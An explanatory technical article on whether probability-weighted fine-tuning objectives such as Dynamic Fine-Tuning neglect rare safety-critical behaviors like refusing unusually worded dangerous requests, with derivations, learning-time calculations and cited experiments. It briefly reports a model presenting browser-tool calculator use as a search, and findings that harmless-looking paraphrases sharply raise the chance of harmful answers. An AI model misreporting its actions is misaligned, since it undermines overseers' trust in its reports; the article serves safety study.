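# Do likelihood-weighted training objectives neglect rare but safety-critical behaviors?

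## What are likelihood-weighted objectives, and which behaviors count as rare?

Training a language model makes some answers more probable and others less. A likelihood-weighted objective gives more weight to an example, a token or a whole answer when the model already assigns it a higher probability. Several common ways of training chat assistants do this, some by design and some as a side effect of how they collect data. But some of the behaviors that matter most for safety are rare. An assistant may have to decline an oddly worded dangerous request, or avoid a harmful answer that it would otherwise give once in a million conversations. Training that favors what is already probable might do little to fix either problem.

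### Probabilities, losses and gradients

A language model processes text as tokens, each a word or part of a word. At every step, it assigns each token in its vocabulary a probability of coming next, and these probabilities sum to one. In an example from Patel (2025), *Understanding Reinforcement Learning for Model Training, and future directions with GRAPE*, the vocabulary has 32,000 tokens, and training should make "jumps" the most probable token after "The quick brown fox".

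The probability of a whole answer is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, each conditional on the prompt and on the tokens before it. For a prompt x and an answer y of T tokens,

p(y | x) = p(y₁ | x) × p(y₂ | x, y₁) × … × p(y_T | x, y₁, …, y_{T−1}).

Because token probabilities multiply, a long answer can be rare even when each of its tokens is likely. An answer of 200 tokens, each with probability 0.98, has a probability of about 1.8 percent. A single improbable token can also make an answer rare. If the first word of a refusal has probability 0.01, no refusal that opens with that word can have a probability above 0.01.

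A loss is a number that measures how far the model's output is from what the developers want. The gradient of the loss gives, for each parameter, the rate at which the loss changes as that parameter changes. Training takes many small steps in the direction that lowers the loss. Examples with larger gradients change the model more, so an example with a gradient near zero has little effect, however important it was to the people who wrote it.

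Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) further trains a pretrained model on example answers. Its standard loss, the negative log-likelihood (NLL), is the negative logarithm of the probability the model gives each target token, summed over the answer. A target token with probability 0.99 adds about 0.01 to the loss, and one with probability 0.01 adds about 4.6. Developers can teach refusals this way. As Patel describes it, they add questions that invite harmful content to the training data and pair them with answers that decline.

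NLL has its largest gradient on target tokens to which the model assigns low probability. *Beyond Log Likelihood* (Li, Qiu and colleagues, 2025) shows that the gradient with respect to the target token's logit, the raw score from which the model computes a probability, has size 1 − p, where p is the token's probability. The size is therefore 0.99 for a token of probability 0.01 and 0.01 for a token of probability 0.99. The paper calls a loss "prior-averse" if it puts most of its gradient on improbable tokens, and "prior-leaning" if it puts most of it on tokens of medium or high probability. The prior is what the model learned in pretraining. NLL is prior-averse, so it is the natural baseline for judging likelihood-weighted objectives.

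### Four ways the model's own probability enters training

The most direct way to weight an objective by likelihood is to put an explicit weight in the loss. *Probability-Entropy Calibration* (Yu, Wei and colleagues, 2026) writes many fine-tuning losses in one form, −Σ wₜ log pₜ, where pₜ is the probability of the target token at step t and wₜ is its weight. Plain SFT sets every weight to 1. A probability-weighted loss sets each weight to pₜ. The best-known example is Dynamic Fine-Tuning (DFT), from *On the Generalization of SFT* (Wu, Zhou and colleagues, 2025). Such losses are in current use. *PriFT* (2026) groups DFT with TALR and ProFit as methods that emphasize tokens the model already supports, and *Facts Don't Speak Louder than Words* (2026) reports experiments with both NLL and the "recently popularized" loss −p, which has the same gradient as DFT.

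An importance weight adjusts how much a sample from one distribution counts when it is used to represent another. It is the sample's probability under the second distribution divided by its probability under the first. Training needs these weights when the answers came from a source other than the model being trained, often an earlier version of it. The weights correct for answers that the source produced more or less often than the model being trained would.

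Probability can also enter through the choice of data. In self-training, developers train a model on its own answers. They usually select these by rejection sampling, drawing several answers to each prompt and keeping those that pass a check, and then run ordinary SFT on them. The loss contains no special weight, but an answer with probability 0.01 appears only once in a hundred draws on average, and it cannot enter the training data unless it is drawn.

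Reinforcement learning has the same dependence at every step. The model samples complete answers, called rollouts. A checker or a reward model scores them, and the update makes the high-scoring ones more probable. The central quantity is the pass rate, the probability that one sampled answer to a given prompt is acceptable. Davis and Recht (2025), in *What is the objective of reasoning with reinforcement learning?*, prove that when answers are scored only as right or wrong, several popular algorithms all maximize some increasing function of the pass rate. They also point out that if neither the model nor the engineer can produce a correct answer, there are no correct answers to train on, and no refinement of the algorithm can fix that. When acceptable answers are possible but rare, progress may depend on luck. With a pass rate of 0.01, a group of eight rollouts contains no acceptable answer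 about 92 percent of the time.

### Importance weights are a different matter

Importance weights use probabilities, but they don't necessarily neglect rare data. An example from Patel shows why. Someone wants to estimate the average height of the crowd at a basketball event where 5 percent of the people are professional players. The sample has 200 players and 100 other people, so players make up two thirds of it. The correct weight for each person is their group's true share of the crowd divided by its share of the sample. This is 0.05 ÷ 0.667, or 0.075, for each player and 0.95 ÷ 0.333, or 2.85, for everyone else.

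Here the weight lowers the rare group's share because the sample had too many players. If players had made up only 1 percent of the sample, each player's weight would be 0.05 ÷ 0.01, or 5, and the group's share would rise. A correct importance weight restores a group to its true share whether the sample included too many or too few of its members. But if the sample contains no players, weighting can't restore their share because there are no examples to weight.

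Safety researchers use this property to study rare events. In *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026) made deliberately unsafe versions of several models, sampled harmful answers from them, and weighted each answer by its probability under the original model divided by its probability under the unsafe one. With 500 samples, they could estimate harm probabilities of about one in ten thousand, where plain sampling would most likely have found no harmful answers.

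The worry about neglect concerns objectives that give a target more weight when the model assigns it a higher probability. If the weight equals that probability, p, a token with p = 0.9 gets ninety times the weight of a token with p = 0.01, regardless of whether the sample over- or underrepresents either one. Designers can also choose weights that fall as p rises, as in focal loss, an older loss from computer vision. Wu and colleagues describe their own method as the inversion of focal loss.

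### Rare contexts, rare responses and tail failures

"Rare" can refer to the prompt, to the right answer or to the wrong one, and the training problem differs in each case.

A rare context is a kind of prompt or situation that seldom occurs in the training data. OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT's responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) estimates that 0.05 percent of ChatGPT messages contain indicators of suicidal ideation or intent, and that 0.01 percent show possible signs of psychosis or mania. A training set that mirrored this traffic would contain about five messages of the first kind and one of the second in every ten thousand. These estimates are uncertain because, at such low rates, a small change in the counting method changes the result a lot.

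A rare response is a correct answer to which the model gives low probability in a given context, which may itself be ordinary. For example, if a model usually agrees with a popular misconception, the correction is a rare response.

A tail failure is a harmful output that the model very rarely produces. Angell and colleagues gave five safety-tuned models 313 clearly harmful requests, without trying to get around their safety training. When Llama-3.1-8B chose the most probable token at each step, it gave harmful answers to 1.6 percent of the requests. When the researchers drew 10,000 random samples per request, at least one harmful answer appeared for 74 percent of them. For Olmo-3-7B, the safest of the five, the share rose from 0.3 to 17.9 percent. These are small open models, so the figures do not directly apply to the largest assistants. A language model judged whether the answers were harmful,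 and Angell and colleagues acknowledge that such judges make mistakes. With 10,000 samples per request, a false-positive rate of one in ten thousand would be enough to flag most requests. The general finding, that a model can give a safe answer to a request and still have a small probability of giving an unsafe one, does not depend on the exact percentages.

A weight of p depends on how probable the right answer is in its context, not on how common the context is. If a model already gives the right answer a probability of 0.95 in a rare context, the weight barely reduces that example's influence. Learning is limited by the shortage of examples, which also limits plain NLL. When a rare response occurs in a common context, examples may be plentiful, but the weight reduces the influence of each one. Tail failures add another difficulty because SFT data normally contain only good answers. Fine-tuning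 on those can make a bad answer less likely indirectly, by moving probability to other tokens. Reinforcement learning can penalize the bad answer directly, but only after sampling it.

A behavior can be rare in more than one of these senses, and its overall rate doesn't show which ones apply. A model that fails once in a million queries might fail every time on one prompt in a million, or one time in a million on every prompt. Rewording a request can also greatly change the probability of a harmful answer. Angell and colleagues used another model to write 25 harmless-looking paraphrases of each request. For a question about making someone feel inferior because of their gender, they estimated that Phi-4 would answer harmfully with probability 5 × 10⁻¹² in the original wording and 1.5 × 10⁻³ in the worst paraphrase. A refusal rate measured on one phrasing of a request may therefore be a poor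 guide to the rate on another.

### A running example

Suppose an assistant should decline a certain dangerous request. It almost always does when the request is worded plainly, but when the request is worded unusually, it declines with probability 0.01 and otherwise complies. Each of its answers, whatever the prompt, also has a one-in-a-million chance of containing an unrelated harmful failure.

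Any training method applied to this assistant should be evaluated on three separate outcomes: whether the assistant learns to decline the unusual wording, raising the probability from 0.01 toward 1; whether it keeps refusing the plain wording while it trains on something else, such as mathematics; and whether the one-in-a-million failure goes away. Success on one does not guarantee success on another. A weight of p nearly eliminates the updates from examples that would teach the new refusal, but smaller updates might also do less damage to existing refusals. The new refusal is also easier to sample than the failure. A hundred samples of the unusual prompt should include about one acceptable answer that training can build on, while a hundred samples of anything else will almost certainly not include the failure.

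One in a million sounds negligible until one multiplies it by the number of queries. Among N independent samples, Eshra, Al-Lawati and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models*, note, the expected number of events of probability p is Np. At a billion queries that makes 1,000 harmful answers. Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, observe that evaluation sets typically hold hundreds to thousands of queries, while deployed models process billions a day. The chance of seeing the failure at least once in n queries is 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ:

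| Queries | Expected failures | Chance of at least one |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 0.001 | 0.1% |
| 1 million | 1 | 63% |
| 3 million | 3 | 95% |
| 1 billion | 1,000 | practically certain |

A test of a thousand queries will thus miss the failure 999 times in 1,000. In *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026), OpenAI used new models to replay conversations from past traffic, about 1.3 million in all, but it still does not expect the method to measure behaviors rarer than 1 in 200,000 messages, and the failure in the example is five times rarer than that. In the full paper on the method, *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026) also report a forecast of 1.7 cases per 100,000 for one misbehavior in GPT-5.4, in which the model used a browser tool as a calculator and presented this as a search. The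 real rate was 35.2 per 100,000. They attribute most of the error to differences between the simulated environment and the real one, which a larger sample would not have fixed.

A thousand rude remarks in a billion answers is tolerable, but Jones and colleagues point out that for the gravest harms, a single failure can be catastrophic. The unusual request can cause about as many failures. If one query in a million takes that form, a billion queries contain 1,000 of them, and the assistant complies with about 990. Once developers know the unusual wording, they can write it down and train on it, whereas with the other failure they have no particular prompt to start from.

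## What happens when each token's loss is weighted by its own probability?

Suppose the developers of the assistant in the running example add the oddly worded request to the fine-tuning data, paired with a refusal. The model assigns the first word of that refusal a probability of 0.01, so under plain NLL the word gets one of the largest gradients in the batch. Dynamic Fine-Tuning (DFT) multiplies the word's loss by its probability, 0.01. The argument for this weighting comes from reinforcement learning and is unrelated to refusals.

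### The hidden factor in ordinary fine-tuning

Reinforcement learning maximizes the expected reward of the answers a model samples. Let π(y | x) be the probability the model gives to a whole answer y, r(x, y) the reward for that answer, and ∇ the gradient with respect to the model's parameters. The gradient of the expected reward, known as the policy gradient, is the average over sampled answers of

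r(x, y) × ∇ log π(y | x).

Policy-gradient training samples answers from the model and raises each one's log-probability in proportion to its reward. Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) instead takes a demonstrated answer y* and follows ∇ log π(y* | x), where π(y* | x) is the probability the model assigns to y* given the prompt x.

Wu and colleagues write SFT in the same form as the policy gradient by means of an importance weight. Imagine sampling answers from the model and counting only those that match y* exactly. A match turns up with probability π(y* | x), so dividing by that probability recovers the SFT gradient:

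∇ log π(y* | x) = average over sampled y of [ 1(y = y*) × 1/π(y | x) × ∇ log π(y | x) ],

where 1(y = y*) is 1 for an exact match and 0 otherwise. On this reading, SFT is reinforcement learning with a reward of 1 for reproducing the demonstration word for word, multiplied by a factor 1/π. *GFT* (2026), which repeats the derivation, calls this a degenerate case with an extremely sparse reward and high variance.

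Wu and colleagues blame the factor 1/π for SFT's weak generalization. When the model gives the demonstration a low probability, the factor becomes very large, and they argue that this destabilizes training and makes the model overfit rare exact matches. DFT cancels the factor by multiplying the loss by the probability. The version they use works token by token:

L = −Σ sg(pₜ) log pₜ.

Here sg, for "stop gradient", means the optimizer treats the weight as a constant. Since ∇ log p equals ∇p / p, multiplying by p leaves ∇p, so DFT has the same gradient as the loss −p. Without the stop-gradient, the derivative of −p log p with respect to p would be −(1 + log p). This is positive whenever p is below about 0.37, so gradient descent would make an improbable target even less probable.

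The algebra is correct, but it doesn't show that SFT has a defect. The factor 1/π cancels the probability of a match, so every demonstration counts once. SFT also avoids the variance of a sampled estimate because it computes its gradient directly from the demonstration. Wu and colleagues offer the reinforcement-learning reading only as a theoretical lens.

The inverse-probability factor is useful for rare responses. It is a correct importance weight, so an improbable demonstration counts in proportion to its share of the training data. Without the factor, the update for a token equals the average update reinforcement learning would give if the model sampled one token and earned a reward of 1 for matching the demonstration. A refusal that the model would have produced once in a hundred samples then gets a hundredth of the update it would get with the factor.

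### Where in a refusal the weight falls

Weighting a whole answer by its probability would shrink the loss much more than weighting each token, because a long answer is improbable even when each of its tokens is likely. When Wu and colleagues tried this on a small mathematics model, the loss carried almost no information and accuracy barely changed, so they weighted each token separately.

Weighting each token's loss by its probability reduces the loss much more for the opening of a refusal than for the rest of it. Suppose a refusal has 30 tokens, where the first has probability 0.01 and the other 29 have probability 0.9 each. SFT computes each token's probability given the earlier tokens of the demonstration, so the later tokens can have high probability even if the model would never have started the refusal itself. The first token contributes about 25 percent of the total gradient on the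 target logits under NLL, but only about 0.4 percent under DFT. Under DFT, almost all of the example's influence therefore goes to refining the wording of a refusal the model can already write, and very little goes to making the model start one.

Most improbable tokens, however, can be ignored with little harm. In the models Wu and colleagues trained with DFT, the least probable tokens were mostly connectives and punctuation, such as "the", "let" and commas. Yu and colleagues give the example of "essentially", which may have a low probability only because "basically" would have worked as well.

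A weight of p treats a target with many acceptable substitutes the same as an equally unlikely first word of a missing refusal. In the first case, the model spreads the remaining probability over the substitutes, whereas an assistant that complies 99 percent of the time may put nearly all of it on one compliant opening. The weight doesn't reflect this difference because it depends only on the target's own probability.

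### Importance-weighted fine-tuning starts from equal weights

A second method, published within weeks of DFT, also starts from the link between SFT and reinforcement learning, but its weight measures something else. Qin and Springenberg (2025), in *Supervised Fine Tuning on Curated Data is Reinforcement Learning*, consider answers that come from some reference distribution π_ref and pass a filter for success. The model's expected reward is the average, over answers from the reference, of (π/π_ref) × R, where R is 1 for a success and 0 for a failure. For any positive number u, u ≥ 1 + log u. Applying this to the ratio π/π_ref gives, up to terms that don't depend on the model,

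expected reward ≥ average of R × log π(y | x).

The right-hand side is the log-likelihood of the successful answers, which SFT maximizes. SFT on filtered data therefore raises a lower bound on the expected reward. The bound becomes looser as the model moves away from the reference.

To tighten the bound, Qin and Springenberg introduce an auxiliary distribution q and weight each answer by q(y | x) / π_ref(y | x). They use a slightly outdated copy of the model in training as q. In theory, π_ref should be the distribution that produced the data, but their language-model demonstrations came from Google's Gemini, whose probabilities they could not compute, so they used the starting model instead. Every answer therefore begins with a weight of about 1, whether its probability is 0.9 or 0.01.

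The weight then depends on how much the probability has changed. If a refusal's probability rises from 0.01 to 0.03, its raw importance weight becomes 3, while its DFT weight would be only 0.03. If another answer's probability falls from 0.5 to 0.25, its importance weight drops to 0.5. Importance-weighted SFT therefore does not penalize an answer for starting out rare, but it can amplify gains or losses in probability that occur early in training.

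Qin and Springenberg give an example with two levers, where the right lever always gives a reward, the left one does so half the time, and the reference policy chooses each equally often. Two thirds of the rewarded pulls are therefore on the right lever. SFT copies that proportion and earns a reward five times in six. Importance weighting moves the model toward the right lever until it never pulls the left. That is the best policy here, but they list the collapse onto one action as a failure mode and warn that unbounded weights could discard too much of the data.

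Unlike DFT, *Proximal Supervised Fine-Tuning* (2025) limits the weights. For each token, it divides the current probability by the reference probability and clips the ratio at 0.2 and 1.8. If the weights stay in that range, no token can count more than nine times as much as another.

*Anchored Supervised Fine-Tuning* (Zhu, Su and colleagues, 2025) shows that DFT fits the same framework, with q proportional to the data distribution multiplied by the model's current probabilities. It proves that this gives a tighter bound than SFT whenever those probabilities differ between demonstrations. With a tighter bound, the loss follows expected reward more closely, and reward here is the chance of reproducing a demonstration by sampling. A model can raise its average reward by getting better at the demonstrations it already tends to produce, so a tighter bound does not protect the improbable ones.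 The paper also identifies a feedback loop in which q concentrates on a shrinking part of the training data. To contain this loop, it adds a penalty for drifting from the starting model.

### The gradient at each probability

Li and colleagues put NLL and the probability-weighted loss in one family:

f(p) = (1 − p^α) / α.

As α approaches 0, f(p) approaches −log p, which is NLL. At α = 1, f(p) is 1 − p, which has the same gradient as −p. Larger values of α shift the weighting further toward tokens that are already probable.

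Two factors determine the gradient on the correct token's logit. The slope of f is −p^(α−1), and a small increase in the logit raises p at the rate p(1 − p). Their product has size

p^α (1 − p).

| Probability of the correct token | NLL (α → 0) | α = 1 | α = 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.10 | 0.09 | 0.035 |
| 0.5 | 0.50 | 0.25 | 0.0005 |
| 0.01 | 0.99 | 0.0099 | 10⁻²⁰ |

When a token's probability p is 0.9, NLL and the probability-weighted loss have almost the same gradient with respect to the token's logit. When p is 0.01, the weighted loss's gradient is 100 times smaller, and if the weight is p^α with α = 10, the gradient is so small that rounding errors would swamp it. The weighted gradient is largest at p = α/(1 + α), which is 0.5 for α = 1 and about 0.91 for α = 10.

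The formula for α = 1, p(1 − p), is symmetric around one half, so a token with probability 0.01 gets the same gradient as one with probability 0.99, which the model has practically mastered. Under NLL, the improbable token's gradient would be 99 times as large as the other's. Losses with a hard cutoff go further. ProFit, for example, drops every target token whose probability is below a threshold, so the first word of the rare refusal would get no direct update until training on something else had raised its probability above that threshold.

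Li and colleagues' derivation also covers tokens other than the target. If the target has probability p and another token has probability pᵢ, the gradient that pushes down the other token's logit has size p^α × pᵢ. For a wrong token with a probability of one in a million, that gradient is at most one millionth, whatever the value of α. Changing the weight on good answers therefore does little, at least directly, to prevent such rare failures.

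### How long one rare refusal takes to learn

The table shows gradients at one moment, but the gradient changes as p rises. The total learning time shows the cumulative effect. The simplest model is gradient flow, which treats training steps as infinitely small, so time is the number of steps multiplied by the learning rate. The calculation here uses one example in which only the correct token's logit changes.

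The logit z grows at the rate p^α (1 − p), and p changes by p(1 − p) for each unit of z. Multiplying the two gives

- for NLL, dp/dt = p(1 − p)²;
- for the probability-weighted loss, dp/dt = p²(1 − p)².

Integrating from a starting probability p₀ up to 0.5 gives the learning time. For NLL it is 2 + log((1 − p₀)/p₀) − 1/(1 − p₀). For the probability-weighted loss it is 1/p₀ + 2 log((1 − p₀)/p₀) − 1/(1 − p₀).

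| Starting probability | Time to 0.5 under NLL | Time to 0.5 with probability weighting | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 3.1 | 13.3 | 4 |
| 0.01 | 5.6 | 108 | 19 |
| 0.0001 | 10.2 | 10,017 | 981 |

Making the starting probability ten times smaller adds only about 2.3 units of time under NLL, but makes the time roughly ten times longer under probability weighting. With probability weighting, going from 0.01 to 0.5 takes 108 units, and about 51 of those are spent going from 0.01 to 0.02. NLL goes from 0.01 to 0.02 in 0.7 units.

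Several features of real training would change these numbers. If the refusal has a single competitor whose logit can also change, both times halve and the ratio stays the same. A higher learning rate would speed up learning of the refusal, but also of everything else in the batch. Optimizers such as AdamW, which Wu and colleagues used, rescale each parameter's update by the recent size of its gradients. This would largely cancel a weight that shrank all gradients equally, but it cannot restore the balance between an improbable token and the probable ones that move the same parameters.

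Shared parameters matter more than any of these. In the one-logit model, p can only rise, because only its own gradient changes it. In a neural network, every example changes parameters that other examples also use. Training on plainly worded refusals might also raise the probability of the unusual wording, enough to take it out of the range where learning is slow, but training on thousands of helpful answers might lower that probability faster than the wording's own weak gradient can raise it.

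*PriFT* fine-tuned LLaMA-2-7B with DFT on 10,000 medical exam questions and tracked the answer tokens of 64 other examples, sorted into five groups by how highly the original model had ranked them. The median probability rose to nearly 1 in the highly ranked groups and fell toward zero in the lowest. Plain SFT produced a weaker version of the same pattern, so DFT amplified the effect but was not its only cause. The model had not trained on those 64 examples, so their token probabilities changed entirely through shared parameters.

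Wu and colleagues found a similar pattern on the training set itself. SFT mostly raised the probabilities of the least likely tokens, while DFT increased the number of tokens in both the highest and lowest probability ranges. Reinforcement-learning methods did the same as DFT, but less strongly. Shared parameters could explain why some tokens lost probability, but so could direct competition between different continuations of the same or similar contexts in the data. Such competition changes what the model would learn even with unlimited training time.

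### What repeated weighting converges to

Hu, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Privileged Fine-Tuning*, calculate which distribution the weighted losses lead to when the data contains more than one answer for a context. At the start of each round k, they compute the weights from the current model, pₖ, and hold them fixed. They then assume that training finds the exact optimum for those weights.

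In a given context, a token v appears in the data with frequency p_data(v) and has weight pₖ(v). The loss is −Σ p_data(v) pₖ(v) log p(v), and a loss of this form is smallest when p is proportional to the coefficients of the logarithm. So

pₖ₊₁(v) ∝ p_data(v) × pₖ(v).

The next round multiplies by the data distribution again, and after k rounds

pₖ(v) ∝ p₀(v) × p_data(v)^k.

The exponent grows with every round, so the most frequent token in the data gains probability relative to the others. Its probability approaches 1 if no other token is equally frequent and the starting model gave it a probability above zero. Hu and colleagues call this dynamic weighting, because the weights change with the model.

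Static weighting takes the weights from a frozen model, which in PriFT is the model before fine-tuning. The target therefore stays fixed during training and equals the data distribution multiplied by the frozen model's probabilities, rescaled to sum to one.

Suppose that in one context, 5 percent of the answers in the training data are refusals and the rest comply, while the model starts out refusing half the time. Each answer's first token shows whether it is a refusal. Under NLL, the model settles at 5 percent refusals. With dynamic weighting, each round divides the odds of refusing by 19, because compliant answers are 19 times as common in the data. After three full rounds, about 0.015 percent of the model's answers are refusals. The table compares this case with two others. The static weights come from the starting model.

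| Refusals in the data | Refusals before training | NLL | Static weighting | Dynamic weighting after 1, 2 and 3 rounds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 1% | 100% | 100% | 100%, 100%, 100% |
| 95% | 1% | 95% | 16% | 16%, 78%, 99% |
| 5% | 50% | 5% | 5% | 5%, 0.28%, 0.015% |

In the middle row, 95 percent of the demonstrations refuse, but the model trained with static weights ends up refusing only 16 percent of the time, however long it trains, because the frozen prior keeps the weight on refusals low. Dynamic weights also start low, but they rise as the model learns to refuse, which lets it overcome the initial bias. A frozen prior thus prevents minority answers from being progressively eliminated, but it can also preserve the mistake that the developers wanted to correct.

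This result depends heavily on the assumption of exact optimization, which skips the slow learning. In the top row, one round takes the model from 1 percent refusals to 100 percent. In the learning-time calculation for the same situation, it took 108 units just to get halfway.

The assumption also exaggerates how quickly a minority answer disappears. DFT takes small gradient steps on −p and updates its weights each time, and the factor that slows the learning of a rare answer also slows its disappearance. Under gradient flow, if both answers start equally likely, 5 percent of the data are refusals and both logits are free to move, the probability of refusal falls to 5 percent after about 14 units of time, to 1 percent after about 60, and to the third round's 0.015 percent only after about 3,800.

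The direction of the change doesn't depend on the rounds. Minimizing the loss −p maximizes the chance that one sample from the model matches one demonstration. A model that refuses 5 percent of the time, as the data does, matches with probability 0.05² + 0.95² = 0.905, while a model that always complies matches with probability 0.95. Always giving the majority answer is therefore the optimum, and gradient descent moves toward it from any initial refusal probability between 0 and 1. When Hu and colleagues tracked next-token distributions during real training, DFT quickly put nearly all the probability on the top-ranked token, while SFT left it more spread out.

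### Contexts with one right answer and contexts with several

Whether probability weighting neglects a refusal therefore depends on what other answers the data contain for the same context. If refusal is the only answer, every loss in the family reaches its minimum when the model always refuses. The model may still fail to learn the refusal because its gradient is weak or because other examples outweigh it through shared parameters. More training time or more copies of the example can help. If the data also contain compliant answers, and these outnumber the refusals, the model minimizes the probability-weighted loss by never refusing, so more training makes the neglect worse.

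Losing a minority answer isn't always harmful. The 5 percent could come from annotators who mistakenly refused a harmless request, in which case removing those answers would reduce over-refusal. They could also be the only answers written by someone who recognized the danger. The loss treats both cases the same if their frequencies and probabilities match.

A network can treat two different prompts as nearly the same, so mixed contexts can arise even though the same prompt seldom appears twice with opposite answers in real data. Suppose the oddly worded dangerous request resembles 19 harmless questions, and the model's internal representations barely separate them. During training, the 20 prompts act as one context with 5 percent refusals. As the model learns to separate the dangerous prompt, it becomes a context of its own with a single right answer. NLL keeps a strong gradient on the refusal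 while this happens, which helps the model make the separation, but probability weighting weakens that gradient.

Refusals can disappear even when they are the majority of answers, because the calculation applies to individual tokens and not to kinds of behavior. Suppose 60 percent of the answers in a context are refusals, split equally between openings with "I", "Sorry" and "Unfortunately", and the other 40 percent comply and begin with "Sure". Each refusal opening then makes up only 20 percent of the data, so "Sure" is the most common first token. If the model starts with equal probabilities for all four, the share of refusals under exact dynamic weighting is 60 percent after one round, 43 percent after two and 27 percent after three, and it continues to fall toward zero. If every refusal opened with the same word, the share would instead rise toward 100 percent.

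## When does ignoring improbable tokens help, and when does it fail?

Few improbable tokens in a fine-tuning set are the first words of refusals. Others are errors, arbitrary choices of wording, or information the model has yet to learn. A loss that neglects improbable tokens should work well when most of them are errors or arbitrary wording, and badly when most carry new knowledge. To test when this neglect helps, Li and colleagues fine-tuned eight base models with NLL and with the probability-weighted loss −p. They evaluated the models on 27 benchmarks in seven domains: mathematics, medicine, word puzzles, programming, general instruction following, factual questions, and languages with little training text.

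### From mathematics to puzzles

Before fine-tuning, Li and colleagues measured the average probability that each base model assigned to the tokens of the training answers. It was about 0.8 for mathematics, 0.5 to 0.6 for medicine, and 0.01 to 0.07 for "figfont" puzzles, in which the model must read a word drawn in large letters made of keyboard characters. They call this ordering the model-capability continuum, which runs from a strong end, where pretraining has covered the task well, to a weak end, where it has hardly covered the task at all.

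| Task | Model | Correct before training (%) | NLL (%) | Probability-weighted loss (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | 14.97 | 17.00 | 32.75 |
| Mathematics | LLaMA-3.1-8B | 0.91 | 6.49 | 10.56 |
| Medicine | Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 27.55 | 33.56 | 33.83 |
| Medicine | LLaMA-3.1-8B | 21.89 | 47.23 | 45.89 |
| Figfont puzzles | Qwen2.5-7B | 0.00 | 35.20 | 0.00 |
| Figfont puzzles | LLaMA-3.1-8B | 0.00 | 1.34 | 0.00 |

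LLaMA-3.1-8B appears in all three domains and shows the same reversal, so differences between models can't be the whole explanation. But the 35.20 percent on puzzles is exceptional, since the other three models solved at most 1.34 percent of them, even with NLL.

The weighted loss also did badly on a more lenient score, which measures from 0 to 100 how closely the answer's spelling matches the correct word. Qwen2.5-7B scored 44.92 before training, 82.48 after training with NLL, and 10.15 after training with the weighted loss. The model trained with the weighted loss solved no puzzles, even though training raised the average probability of the training tokens from 0.07 to 0.32 (NLL raised it to 0.65).

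Li and colleagues also tested a more practical task at the weak end. They trained two models on 95,000 examples in seven languages, including Marathi, Swahili and Zulu, and tested them on general knowledge and reasoning. LLaMA-3.1-8B averaged 16.1 percent with NLL and 11.5 percent with the weighted loss, up from 7.1 percent before training. Qwen2.5-7B averaged 16.2 percent with NLL and 13.3 percent with the weighted loss, up from 7.7 percent. In Telugu, however, the weighted loss lowered LLaMA's score from 5.0 percent to 2.5 percent, while NLL raised it to 13.3 percent.

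In programming, which Li and colleagues place at the strong end, the weighted loss scored higher, 77.8 percent to 74.7. In general instruction following, the better loss depended on model size. A judge preferred the weighted-loss model's answers 42 percent of the time at 3 billion parameters, 49 percent at 7 billion and 57 percent at 14 billion. The larger models also trained with lower learning rates, so size may not be the only cause.

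### Dropping the improbable tokens altogether

The weighted loss may outperform NLL on mathematics because it emphasizes probable tokens or because it neglects improbable ones. To separate these explanations, Li and colleagues trained with plain NLL but dropped every target token with a probability below 0.2. Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B then averaged 32.04 percent, recovering about 95 percent of the weighted loss's gain over NLL. Two other models recovered 94 percent of the gain, and Qwen2.5-Math-7B averaged 38.16 percent with the threshold, compared with 36.51 percent with the weighted loss. Neglecting improbable tokens is therefore enough to produce nearly all of the gain.

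In a second experiment, Li and colleagues ranked the training tokens by their probability under the base model and trained on different slices. The least probable tenth accounted for most of NLL's shortfall. Training on only the most probable tenth worked better than training with NLL on all tokens, while training on only improbable tokens worked badly. They conclude that for a strong model, improbable tokens act mainly as noise.

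That conclusion applies to improbable tokens as a group. A benchmark average can rise when training discards the least probable tenth of tokens, even if a few of them were essential to some rare behavior. Training on the most probable tenth probably helped the model use what it had learned in pretraining. The model could already predict those tokens almost perfectly, so it can't have learned much new mathematics from them.

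The gain on mathematics may also depend on how the researchers sampled answers. Li and colleagues sampled math answers at random from the model's probabilities, but for medicine and puzzles they took the most probable token at each step. Sharpening, which concentrates probability on answers that were already likely, helps more under random sampling because the model strays from its best answer less often. *PriFT* also used plain random sampling and reports that DFT beat NLL by 12 points on Qwen2.5-Math-7B. Hu and colleagues restricted sampling to more probable tokens and found a lead of only 2 points on the same model. They also used less data and a lower learning rate, so sampling may explain only part of the difference.

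### The theorem depends on wrong labels

Li and colleagues also offer a theorem to explain the reversal. It compares how quickly two losses reduce the model's true error at the start of training. They assume that a weak model spreads its probability evenly over the vocabulary. For a strong model, they assume that the training token and the correct token together have a probability of at least 0.55 in at least 70 percent of cases. In the math data, between 73 and 81 percent of training tokens had a probability above 0.55. They also assume that every context has exactly one correct next token and that training can move each token's logit independently.

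In the proof, NLL reduces error faster than the weighted loss on correctly labeled tokens, however strong the model is. The weighted loss can do better only on mislabeled tokens, where the training token differs from the correct one, because it learns the wrong token more slowly. It therefore wins for strong models only if enough labels are wrong. For weak models, NLL wins unless nearly all labels are wrong.

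The formal theorem has a further condition that this pair of losses doesn't meet. The difference between the two losses' weights, which is 1 − p here, must stay below a constant c for tokens with p under 0.55 and above a constant d for p between 0.55 and 0.95, where c is less than 10d. But 1 − p approaches 1 for improbable tokens and falls to 0.05 at p = 0.95, so c must be at least 1 while 10d can be at most 0.5. The theorem as stated therefore doesn't establish that the weighted loss beats NLL at the strong end, and the evidence for that is experimental.

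An experiment on factual questions supports the idea that ignoring improbable tokens helps when labels are wrong. Qwen2.5-14B answered 82.2 percent of the questions in OpenBookQA, a multiple-choice science test, correctly before any training. With clean labels, NLL raised this to 95.0 percent and the weighted loss to 93.4. When Li and colleagues corrupted what they describe as a small share of the labels, the weighted loss reached 91.6 percent, but NLL fell to 27.0. This steep fall is puzzling because a model trained with NLL on mostly correct labels should still rank the correct answer first. The clean result is easier to explain. NLL did better, even though the model was already strong at the task, because the improbable labels were right.

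### An anchor and a frozen prior

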